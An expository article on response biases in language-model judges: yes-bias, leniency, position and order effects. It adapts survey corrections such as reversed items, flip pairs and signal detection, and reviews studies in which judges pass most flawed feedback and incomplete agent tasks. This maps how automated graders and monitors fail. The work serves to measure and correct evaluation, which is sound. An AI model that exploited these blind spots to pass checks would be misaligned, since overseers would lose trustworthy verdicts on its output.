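# Response styles in language model judges and the survey methods that correct for them

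## Language model judges and the idea of a response style

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a text, usually one that another language model wrote. Developers use LLM judges to rank models, select training data and monitor the output of deployed systems, mostly because there is too much text for people to read. The judge receives the text, instructions on what to look for and an answer format, which may be a yes-or-no verdict, a rating on a numbered scale or a choice between two texts.

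The format of a question can change a language model's answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned two-way choices about legal texts into yes-or-no questions, and the rewording alone shifted the answers of all five models in the study. Survey researchers found the same problem in people long before language models existed. They call one large part of it response style, a respondent's stable tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the content of the item (a single question or statement). They have also developed methods to measure response styles and remove them from the data. Whether those methods work on LLM judges depends on whether the judges' errors have the same structure as those of human respondents.

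### One answer in three formats

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why leap years exist. The chatbot answers that the Earth takes about 365.25 days to circle the Sun, so the calendar needs an extra day every four years. This answer is correct but incomplete. The true figure is slightly under 365.25, so the calendar skips the leap day in century years not divisible by 400, such as 1900.

A developer might ask the judge whether an answer is correct, yes or no. If the answer is mostly correct, the judge has to decide how much error to allow, and a judge that tends to say "yes" will pass this answer and some worse ones.

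The developer asks the judge to rate the answer's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. A 3 and a 4 are both defensible because the text doesn't define a 4, so two judges that agree about every fact can still give different numbers. Messick's *Response Sets* describes the same effect in people filling in interest inventories. One person marks "like" for anything they don't dislike, while another marks it only for things they actively desire, so their scores differ even though their interests match.

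For a pairwise choice, the judge also sees a second answer, which covers the century rule but rambles, and has to pick the better of the two. The judge doesn't need a cutoff or a scale, but one answer has to come first in the prompt, and the judge may favor an answer only because of its position.

### Respondents and raters

People who fill in a personality questionnaire usually report on themselves, whereas an LLM judge rates something else. The judge is therefore more like an examiner who marks essays than a typical survey respondent. Researchers who study examiners call their errors "rater effects". *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogs effects that researchers had studied over three-quarters of a century.

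Both literatures apply to language model judges. Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown report in *Response biases* that people show response styles when they describe other people, experiences or services, just as they do in self-reports. Severity and halo occur only when someone rates an outside target. The table lists the main tendencies from both fields. The effects on means and spread in its first four rows follow Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's *Response Styles in Survey Research*.

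| Tendency | What the respondent or rater does | Usual mark on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence (in a judge, yes-bias) | Agrees or affirms regardless of content | Higher means |
| Disacquiescence | Disagrees or denies regardless of content | Lower means |
| Extreme responding | Overuses the end categories of a scale | Wider spread |
| Midpoint responding | Overuses the middle category | Means near the midpoint, narrower spread |
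| Position bias (an order effect) | Prefers an option because of where it stands | Choices that change when the options trade places |
| Severity and leniency | Scores the same work lower, or higher, than other raters do | One rater's scores all shift together |
| Halo | Lets one overall impression spill into separate scores | Separate criteria that correlate too strongly |

Order effects can go in either direction. Holbrook and colleagues (2007) call it "primacy" when people choose an option more often if it comes early in a list, and "recency" when they choose it more often if it comes late. They include questions with only two options, which are the human counterpart of a language model judge's pairwise choice.

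Eckes's *Rater effects* uses "central tendency" and "extremity" for midpoint and extreme responding by an examiner. Acquiescence and leniency look alike but are different biases. An acquiescent judge agrees that the leap-year answer is accurate, and would also agree that it is inaccurate. A lenient judge agrees with the first statement and rejects the second, because it overrates the answer. If "yes" is favorable to the answer on every question on the form, the two judges produce identical scores.

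Halo is harder to establish than the table suggests. A judge that scores the leap-year answer on accuracy, completeness and style might give three 5s because the prose is fluent. But good writers are often accurate too, so some of the correlation between the scores is real, and the correlation alone doesn't show how much is halo. One remedy that Wetzel and colleagues describe is to add criteria with no plausible connection to the others and use any correlation among those as the baseline for halo.

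Wetzel and colleagues distinguish response styles from careless responding, which involves no preference for particular categories, and from socially desirable responding, where people have to read the item to know which answer makes them look good. By the same test, a judge that overrates long answers does not have a response style. It is reacting to a property of the text, and changing the response scale may not correct that.

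### Why people answer this way

The psychologist Lee Cronbach gave an early definition of "response set" in 1946. As Messick reports it, a response set is a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer items differently than they would if the same content came in another form. The definition does not specify how long the disposition lasts. In 1958 Jackson and Messick proposed the name "response style" for lasting response sets that reflect something significant about the personality.

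The best-documented case is acquiescence. Krosnick's 1999 review of survey research collects several demonstrations of it. People should agree with one of two opposite statements ("I enjoy socializing", "I don't enjoy socializing") and disagree with the other, so their two answers should be strongly negatively correlated. Across more than 40 studies, the average correlation was only −0.22. In seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In another demonstration, experimenters gave people no question and told them to guess which answer the experimenter had in mind. People guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". Krosnick puts the average effect of acquiescence at about 10%.

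Psychologists have mostly explained this by a lasting personal trait. Some people are agreeable in all their dealings, and questionnaires are one more occasion for it. The explanation predicts that the same people should acquiesce again and again, and up to a point they do. In the figures Krosnick gives, the tendency correlates with itself at about 0.75 over one month and 0.67 over four months, but only about 0.35 over four years. It also carries over weakly between sets of items on different subjects: the average correlation is 0.34 for agree/disagree questions and 0.16 for yes/no questions. So a general disposition exists, but it accounts for a modest part of what a person does on any one questionnaire. (Sociologists have proposed deference to interviewers of higher status instead. About as many studies contradict that as support it.)

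The other standard explanation is limited effort, which Krosnick called satisficing in 1991, borrowing Herbert Simon's word for settling on an answer that is good enough. To answer a question well, a person has to interpret it, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgment and choose the option that fits. In weak satisficing, the person takes less care over all four steps, while in strong satisficing they skip the search and the judgment and pick whatever looks reasonable from the wording.

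Acquiescence can arise either way. People tend to start by looking for reasons to agree with a statement, and a weak satisficer tires before reaching the reasons to disagree. A strong satisficer agrees because agreeing is polite. The same account covers several other rows of the table:

- Someone reading a printed list may take the first acceptable option, which produces primacy. Every order effect that Krosnick found in studies with printed options was a primacy effect.
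- When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last one is freshest in memory, and nearly all the effects in those studies were recency effects.
- The middle of a scale is a safe place to put an answer one has not thought about.
- A person rating many things on one scale can give them all the same score.

Respondents should satisfice more when the task is hard, when they are less able or when they are less motivated. The evidence mostly supports this. Acquiescence is more common among people with more limited cognitive skills, on difficult questions and after fatigue sets in. However, Krosnick himself reports that people who care less about a topic do not acquiesce more, although their low motivation should make them do so.

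I doubt either explanation alone accounts for how people respond, and the two lead to different tests when the respondent is a language model judge.

If a judge's bias works like a trait, it should be similar across tasks. If it works like satisficing, it should increase with task difficulty and decrease as models become more capable. Unlike a human respondent, a model doesn't get bored, but task difficulty and model ability both vary, and researchers can measure them.

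### Separating quality from bias

A small equation makes the idea of a response style exact. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used it on personality and risk questionnaires that 56 language models answered about themselves. Carried over to a judge, it reads:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the score the judge gives, and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. θ is the text's latent quality, on the same scale. The bias b is the judge's tendency to score toward the high end of the scale (positive) or the low end (negative), and ε is random error that averages zero. The direction k is +1 for a forward item, where agreement means higher quality ("this answer is accurate"), and −1 for a reverse item, where agreement means lower quality ("this answer is inaccurate").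 In the questionnaire study, θ and b both described the model answering, but here θ describes the text and b describes the judge.

Put in the two values of k and leave out the random error. The average score on forward items, F, and on reverse items, R, are then:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Quality moves the two averages, F and R, in opposite directions, while bias moves them in the same direction. Subtracting R from F therefore cancels the bias b and leaves 2(θ − m), so half the difference estimates θ − m. Adding F and R cancels the quality θ and leaves 2m + 2b, so half the sum, minus m, estimates b.

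Suppose a judge rates the leap-year answer on several items of each kind, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averages 4.5 on the forward items and 2.5 on the reverse items. Half the difference between these averages is 1, and adding it to the midpoint of 3 gives θ = 4.0. Half their sum is 3.5, and subtracting the midpoint gives b = 0.5. A developer who used only forward items would have recorded 4.5 and couldn't have known that 0.5 of it came from the judge.

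More judgments would not have removed b, and they would have made the developer more confident in the wrong number. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent across judgments, the average of n judgments has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred judgments. But b is the same in every judgment, so the forward average approaches 4.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.3 to 4.7 that lies well above the true value of 4.0.

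A constant bias also distorts comparisons between scales, because it affects every score from the same respondent. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite an example from *Response styles in marketing research*, in which Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001) surveyed consumers in 11 European Union countries. Health consciousness and ethnocentrism, which have no obvious connection, correlated at 0.28 before a correction for response styles and at 0.02 after it.

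Baumgartner and Steenkamp also found that the effect of response styles on a scale's score depended on its share of reverse items. This is because, by the equation, a reverse item estimates θ − b instead of θ + b once its score is flipped so that high always means good. If a share p of the items are reverse items, the overall average is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the whole bias remains when there are no reverse items and cancels when half the items are reversed.

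The same arithmetic works for pairwise choices. Meyer and colleagues apply it to gambles in which the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B. For a judge, let x be 1 when it picks the first text and 0 otherwise, so that m is 0.5, and let k indicate whether the text of interest comes first or second. Suppose the judge picks the first text 80% of the time when that text is the leap-year answer and 40% of the time when it is the rival. Then θ, the rate at which the judge prefers the leap-year answer after correcting for position, is 0.7, and b, its position bias, is 0.1.

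The equation models only one kind of bias, a constant shift in one direction. Extreme responding moves scores away from the midpoint on both forward and reverse items, so it makes the half-difference too large and looks like a stronger opinion about quality. Meyer and colleagues leave extreme and midpoint tendencies out of their model and note that including them would require more from the questionnaire's design. The shift also can't stay constant near the ends of a scale, because a judge that already gives a 5 cannot give a higher score.

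Reverse items fail to detect leniency for a different reason. A lenient judge scores forward items too high and reverse items too low, exactly as it would if the text were better than it is. The estimate of b therefore stays at zero, and the leniency inflates the estimate of θ. Adding more reverse items does not help. To detect leniency, the developer has to compare the judge's scores with those of other raters on the same texts, or test the judge on texts whose quality is already known.

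## Yes-bias and leniency in yes-or-no verdicts

A developer who asks a judge "Is this answer accurate? Answer yes or no" may get too many yeses for four different reasons:

- The judge accepts bad work. It misses the errors, or sees them and lets them pass.
- The judge prefers the word "yes" and would give the same verdict less often under another name.
- The judge prefers the first printed option, and the prompt offers "yes" before "no".
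- The judge prefers the affirmative verdict. It tends to affirm whatever the question proposes, even if it has to write "A" instead of "yes".

People use "yes-bias" to mean a preference for the word "yes", for its position in the prompt, or for the affirmative verdict, and also a tendency to accept bad work. The preference for the affirmative verdict is closest to what survey researchers call acquiescence. A single question can't separate the four, because a "yes" is at once a word, a position in the prompt and a verdict on the work. Accepting bad work is the easiest to measure, since it takes only a set of texts whose quality people have already checked.

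### Judges that accept bad work

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each program, and each model then judged all the feedback, labeling every piece "valid" or "invalid". Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, counting a piece as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that was not in the student's program.

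Most judges had a sensitivity (the share of good outputs a judge accepts) above 96%. Their specificity (the share of bad outputs a judge rejects) was mostly below 25%, so most judges accepted more than three quarters of the bad feedback.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad. Given 1,000 pieces of feedback, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would accept 888 of the 925 good ones and reject 19 of the 75 bad ones, so it would be right 91% of the time. A program that always printed "valid" would be right 92.5% of the time. The judge is also a poor filter, since 6.0% of the feedback it accepts is bad, compared with 7.5% of all the feedback.

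These judges were models from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern persists in newer ones. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Most of them accepted almost everything, including failures. A smaller group, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, caught more failures but also wrongly rejected more successes. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which made up two-thirds of all errors.

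Worked examples in the prompt help some judges. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on computer-generated charts, four examples raised Gemini-3-Pro's specificity on chart edits from 64.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5.2's from 69.6% to 82.5%. Of three weaker judges, one got slightly worse and the other two gained at most 4.3 percentage points.

### Majority votes and minority vetoes

One remedy is to let several judges vote. Jain and colleagues used each method to estimate the share of a model's feedback that was valid, and scored the method by its largest error across the six models whose feedback the experts had checked. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points and a majority vote of all 14 by 14.8. Much of the majority vote's error came from missing votes. The judges failed to return a usable label 9.7% of the time, and since a piece of feedback needed eight "valid" votes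 to pass, a missing vote had the same effect as an "invalid" one. When the researchers repaired most of the missing labels, the majority vote's error fell to 4.8 points.

However, the majority rejected only 19.2% of the bad feedback. Voting improves on a single judge when each judge is right more often than wrong and the judges err independently, but here each judge was usually wrong about bad feedback. If 14 judges each rejected 25% of it independently, the majority rule would reject only about 4%. The actual figure was higher because the judges tended to catch the same errors. They also tended to miss the same ones, and about a quarter of the bad feedback got past all 14. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes another language model jury's failure to the same dependence between votes.

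Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges label it invalid. Missing votes barely affect this rule. After the repairs, its largest error was 2.8 points, with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 30.9%.

The veto's error is small partly because its mistakes nearly cancel out. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, the rule accepts about 52 bad ones and rejects about 42 good ones, so the estimated share of valid feedback is 93.5% when the true share is 92.5%. But almost two-thirds of the roughly 65 pieces it rejects are good. A developer could use the rule to estimate how well a model performs, but not to decide which feedback a student should see. The developer also needs human labels to choose the threshold of four, and with such labels a statistical correction of the pass rate did better than any vote.

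### Weak detection or a readiness to accept

Jain and colleagues call their finding "agreeableness bias", but low specificity alone doesn't show that a judge is inclined to agree. A judge that can't find the errors can't tell bad feedback from good, so it will accept both.

Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models that oversee other systems, separates the two explanations. The quantity d′ measures how well a judge distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The criterion c measures how much evidence of a problem the judge needs before it rejects something, so a higher c means more reluctance to reject. If the evidence follows normal curves with equal spread for good and bad work, then:

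d′ = Z(share of bad work rejected) − Z(share of good work rejected)

c = −½ [Z(share of bad work rejected) + Z(share of good work rejected)]

Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity rejects 25% of bad work and 4% of good work, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity of the 14 judges, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Its d′ is also about 1.1, but its c is 0.45. By this calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better at telling bad work from good, but it rejected work more readily.

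*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a different statistical model, which assumes that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, called leniency bias. P_c then equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.21 for the judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, and 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini now looks much better at finding errors as well as less lenient, with a P₊ of 0.74 compared with 0.95 for the other judge. A single pair of sensitivity and specificity figures isn't enough to determine which statistical model is right.

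A high criterion may also be reasonable. When errors are rare and hard to see, accepting nearly everything is the most accurate policy. With a d′ of 1.1 and an error share of 7.5%, a judge that maximized its accuracy would reject only about 4% of the bad feedback. The judges in the study did not know the error share, so they can't have calculated this, but their low specificity is still not evidence that they set the criterion wrongly.

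Thakur and colleagues had judges compare answers to trivia questions with reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but 33.9% of those that gave only part of the required answer, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" for "Edward VI". A judge that agreed regardless of content would have passed both kinds at similar rates. Leniency about omissions would explain both this result and the verdicts on incomplete tasks in *OSReward*, whether the judges overlook omissions or apply a loose standard. Some weaker judges did behave as if content hardly mattered. For example, Llama-2 70B marked a significant number of answers as correct when the whole answer was "Yes" or "Sure".

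The direct test for acquiescence is to ask a reversed question, such as "Is this feedback invalid?", but Jain and colleagues asked the question in only one form. Their prompt also put "valid" before "invalid" and included a worked example of valid feedback, so their results can't separate acquiescence from the other explanations.

### A pull towards "yes" or towards "no"

Braun did reverse the question, in a study of nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In a typical task, the neutral wording asks whether a contract clause is "Valid" or "Void". Other wordings ask for a "yes" or "no" answer to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that models favor the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, but found no consistent pattern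 in German or Polish.

The English results for the plain yes-or-no question fit this conclusion. GPT-4o chose the second option ("Void" in the example) for 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions and answered "no" to 2,145 of the yes-or-no versions.

The results for "Do you disagree?" don't fit the others because Braun compares them with the wrong baseline. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, which Braun counts as a 17% increase over a baseline of 1,265. But "no" here means the clause is valid, an answer GPT-4o gave 2,129 times with the neutral wording. Compared with 2,129, its "no" answers fell by 31%.

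The equation for forward and reverse items offers a check that doesn't depend on the neutral wording. Score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its two shares of yeses should add up to 100%. Half of any excess is the bias b. Braun's English counts give these values:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Bias b towards "yes" |
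|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +0.13 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +0.10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.01 |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. For those four, double yeses outnumbered double noes by 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the human studies that Krosnick reviewed. By the same calculation, all five models leaned towards "yes" in Polish, and the results in German were mixed.

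In Braun's English results, all five models chose the first option less often in these yes-or-no wordings than in the neutral one. The models may have been biased against affirming that a clause was valid, or they may have favored the first option in the neutral wording because it came first, or both. Braun always printed the options in the same order, and "yes" before "no", so the results can't separate these explanations.

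Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found biases in both directions. They gave 29 models 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". In one example, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The right answer is "yes", or "no" if the question begins "Is it false that" instead. In other questions the inference doesn't follow, so the right answers are reversed.

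Hasan and colleagues define bias as a model's accuracy when "yes" is right minus its accuracy when "no" is right. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, and one that always says "no" scores −1. Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The smallest Qwen3 model scored +0.84 and a small Gemma 4 model scored −0.66. Larger models were less extreme but still differed in direction: Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. Only nine models were right more than half the time both when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The researchers turned reasoning off or down where they could, so these are mostly immediate answers.

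The study also shows that a small change in the wording of a reversed question can sharply lower accuracy. Average accuracy was 52.3% for questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and 33.6% when the researchers wrote "not correct" or "not valid" instead. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of yeses rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. I wouldn't call all of that a bias, because in ordinary English "Is it not correct that Savir will come?" invites the reply "Yes, it is correct." A developer who reversed a grading question this way could conclude that the judge was acquiescent when the question was ambiguous.

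### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Even a well-reversed question ties the word "yes" to the affirmative verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate the word from the verdict. It used 20 moral dilemmas, about subjects such as assisted dying and stealing for the poor, that each offer a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping it. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested. The experiment had 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation. The main analysis uses 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a veterinarian.

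The design is built from flip pairs. A flip pair is two versions of a question that pose the same decision and differ in one feature. For example, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" form a pair, because a model that favors breaking the rule should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Let p₊ be the share of trials in which the model favors breaking the rule when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ the share when "no" expresses it. Then:

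stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Its stance is 0.2, a slight preference for breaking the rule, and its pull is −0.6, a strong tendency to say "no". Both measures run from −1 to 1. The pull is twice the b in the equation for forward and reverse items.

Huang then crossed this pair with option order, printing "yes" first in half the trials and "no" first in the other half. Changing the order reverses a preference for a position but not a preference for a word. The average of the pulls in the two orders therefore measures the word effect, and half their difference measures the position effect.

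Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, the largest in the study. Huang's figures imply that its pull was −0.49 when "no" came first. Half the sum of these two values is −0.70, a pull towards the word "no", and half their difference is −0.21, a pull towards whichever option came last.

The word effect could still be a preference for rejecting things. To test this, Huang replaced the answer words with neutral labels, as in "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no". Huang also varied which letter meant yes, which option came first and whether the question asked about approving or opposing, for a total of eight versions. Averaging across them cancels any preference for a letter, a position or a course of action. Huang calls the remaining tendency to answer yes to both "approve" and "oppose" questions verdict attachment.

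| Model, reasoning off | Pull with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 seem to have favored a particular word and a particular position in the prompt, with no detectable preference for affirming or rejecting. The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests, because many of its answers didn't follow the required format, leaving only 11 dilemmas for estimating its verdict attachment.

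GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its pull was close to zero, so a developer who only reversed the question would have found nothing wrong, but with neutral labels it had the largest verdict attachment in the study. Huang found the effect again with other pairs of labels and at every level of reasoning.

I think Huang overstates how much the ordinary yes-or-no test misses. A preference for the affirmative verdict should also produce extra yeses in that test, but Luna gave almost none. Either a bias towards the word "no" cancels out the preference, or the preference arises only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label. In both cases, Luna's plain yes-or-no answers are roughly balanced, and the risk comes when a developer switches to labels.

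The attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero, and Luna now showed a word effect of −0.29 towards "no".

More reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's pull moved 0.70 closer to zero with a reasoning budget, and Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost its position effect at maximum effort but kept its word effect. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one measurable bias.

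The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, σ, which turns any number into a probability:

p₊ = σ((θ + δ)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − δ)/s)

Here θ is the model's stance, which Huang measured separately with rating scales. The shift δ is the effect of the wording, and s sets how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. With δ = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the two probabilities are 62% and 38% for an undecided model (θ = 0), so the wording changes many of its answers. For a model with a firm stance (θ = 0.8), they are 99% and 97%. If judges behave the same way, a developer who tests one only on clearly good and clearly bad work will underestimate its bias on borderline cases.

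The experiment used moral dilemmas rather than grading tasks. The dilemmas have no answer key, so it measures whether a model is consistent but not whether it is right. A model that says "no" when two moral principles conflict may not do the same when it checks a student's code, so the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to judges. A developer could, however, run the same crossed design on grading questions.

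### Verdicts in free text

Huang also tested a format with no "yes", "no" or letter to choose from. The model writes, in its own words, what it would do in the dilemma. A second model then records which course of action the first model chose, or that it made no clear choice.

The models could have avoided making a choice but rarely did. Huang had two transcribers from different model families read 23,035 replies, and both found a clear choice in 97.5% of them. The transcribers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a choice at all. Swapping the order of the transcriber's options changed none of 2,257 recorded choices. Across dilemmas, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stances from the rating scales.

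For grading, the judge would write a short assessment and a second model would convert it to a pass or a fail. The second model's task is easier than grading because it only has to record what the judge concluded. It should also be allowed to record "no clear verdict" so that a person can review those cases. The method should reduce the effects of answer words, labels and print order, although Huang did not test it on grading. It can't fix weak error detection, because a judge that misses the mistake in a piece of feedback will write that the feedback is correct, and the second model will record a pass.

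## Order effects in comparisons and rubrics

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the MT-Bench set of chatbot questions, proposed countering position bias in pairwise choices by judging each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Shi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges for *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text in the prompt.

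### Flips, net direction and false preferences

Researchers measure position bias in three ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different answer when their order is reversed. The net bias, b in the pairwise equation, is the share of choices that go to the first position minus one half. The false-preference rate is how often the judge picks a winner between two identical answers when ties are allowed.

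The table gives all three for two invented judges. Each compares 100 pairs of different answers in both orders and has to pick a winner every time. Each then sees 50 pairs of identical answers, with ties allowed.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins in both orders | 80 pairs | 80 pairs |
| First position wins in both orders | 20 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Second position wins in both orders | 0 pairs | 10 pairs |
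| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| First-position share minus one half | +0.10 | 0 |
| False preferences between identical answers | 0 of 50 (0%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

When the same answer wins in both orders, it wins once from each position, so only flips, where the winner changes with the order, can move the first position's share of wins away from one half. If the first position wins both times on a share f₁ of the pairs and the second position wins both times on a share f₂, the flip rate is f₁ + f₂ and the net bias is (f₁ − f₂)/2. A net bias of 0.10 therefore requires a flip rate of at least 20%, but a judge can flip on 20% of pairs and have no net bias if f₁ and f₂ are both 10%.

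Real judges show both patterns. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The summaries of each article were about equally long, and the judges had to pick a winner. The article came either before or after the two summaries. The net figures below are calculated from the study's counts.

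| Judge | Flip rate, article first | Net bias, article first | Flip rate, summaries first | Net bias, summaries first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | +0.256 | 32.7% | −0.092 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | −0.033 | 45.9% | −0.128 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | +0.019 | 48.6% | −0.159 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | +0.067 | 23.7% | −0.005 |

With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b changed its choice on almost a quarter of the pairs when the two summaries were swapped. It chose the first position both times on 11.3% of the pairs and the second position both times on 12.3%, so its net position bias was almost zero.

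Flips split this evenly between the two positions could be due to chance. Suppose a judge picks a certain answer with probability q on every call, whatever the order. Across the two orders, it picks the first position both times with probability q(1 − q), and the second position both times with the same probability. GPT-OSS-120b is a reasoning judge, and the study's settings did not make such judges deterministic. To separate order effects from chance, a developer has to run both orders, each more than once.

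The direction of the bias also changed with the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary printed next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. A developer who finds that a judge favors the first answer therefore can't assume it will do so in another prompt. (Primacy and recency in people also depend on how the options are presented.)

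Some judges still lean heavily to one side. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position twice in 794 of the 908 comparisons classed as biased, and the first position twice in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to balanced. Of its 142 biased comparisons, it chose the second position twice in 68 and the first position twice in 38.

### Repeatable judges with strong position bias

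Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They report the size of the net bias but not its direction. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models generally showed less bias, but they varied, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. The researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length.

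Norman and colleagues also ran each comparison three to five times and measured how well a judge agreed with itself, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen 3 8B had both the highest self-agreement in the study, 0.992, and the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 with a bias of 0.125. High self-agreement is compatible with position bias because a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly.

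Ties make the exact size of the bias uncertain. MT-Bench allows them, and if a tie counts as not choosing the first position, an impartial judge that ties on 20% of pairs would appear to have a bias of 0.10. Something like this may have affected the figure for Qwen 3 8B. Without ties, a net bias of 0.192 requires a flip rate of at least 38%, but the study reports 19%.

The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder and has one objectively correct answer per comparison. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from just under 4% to about 2%.

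In contrast, Soumik (2026) described position bias as negligible in five of the same models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. This study is also titled *Judging the Judges* but is separate from those by Shi and colleagues and by Thakur and colleagues. Each judge saw 50 pairs of identical answers and could choose the first, the second or a tie. For every judge, the first position's share of wins minus the second's was at most 0.04, a difference of two pairs.

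The two studies use different scales. Without ties, Soumik's measure is twice the net bias, so 0.04 would correspond to 0.02 in the study by Norman and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 in that study, so the conversion widens the gap.

The difference in material is the likelier explanation. Two identical texts are easy to classify as a tie, whereas the answers in MT-Bench differ and the judge usually picks a winner. Soumik's own results on MT-Bench support this. GPT-4o called a tie on 4% of pairs when it was shown each pair in one order. When Soumik ran both orders and counted every disagreement as a tie, the figure rose to 21%, so the two verdicts must have differed on at least 17% of pairs. The finding of negligible bias therefore shouldn't be extended from identical answers to different ones.

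### What duplicate answers can detect

Zheng and colleagues used identical answers as a check in 2023. Usami, Hara and colleagues turned the check into a formal test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026). "Dark current" is the current a light sensor produces in complete darkness, and the researchers use the term for a judge's preference between exact duplicates.

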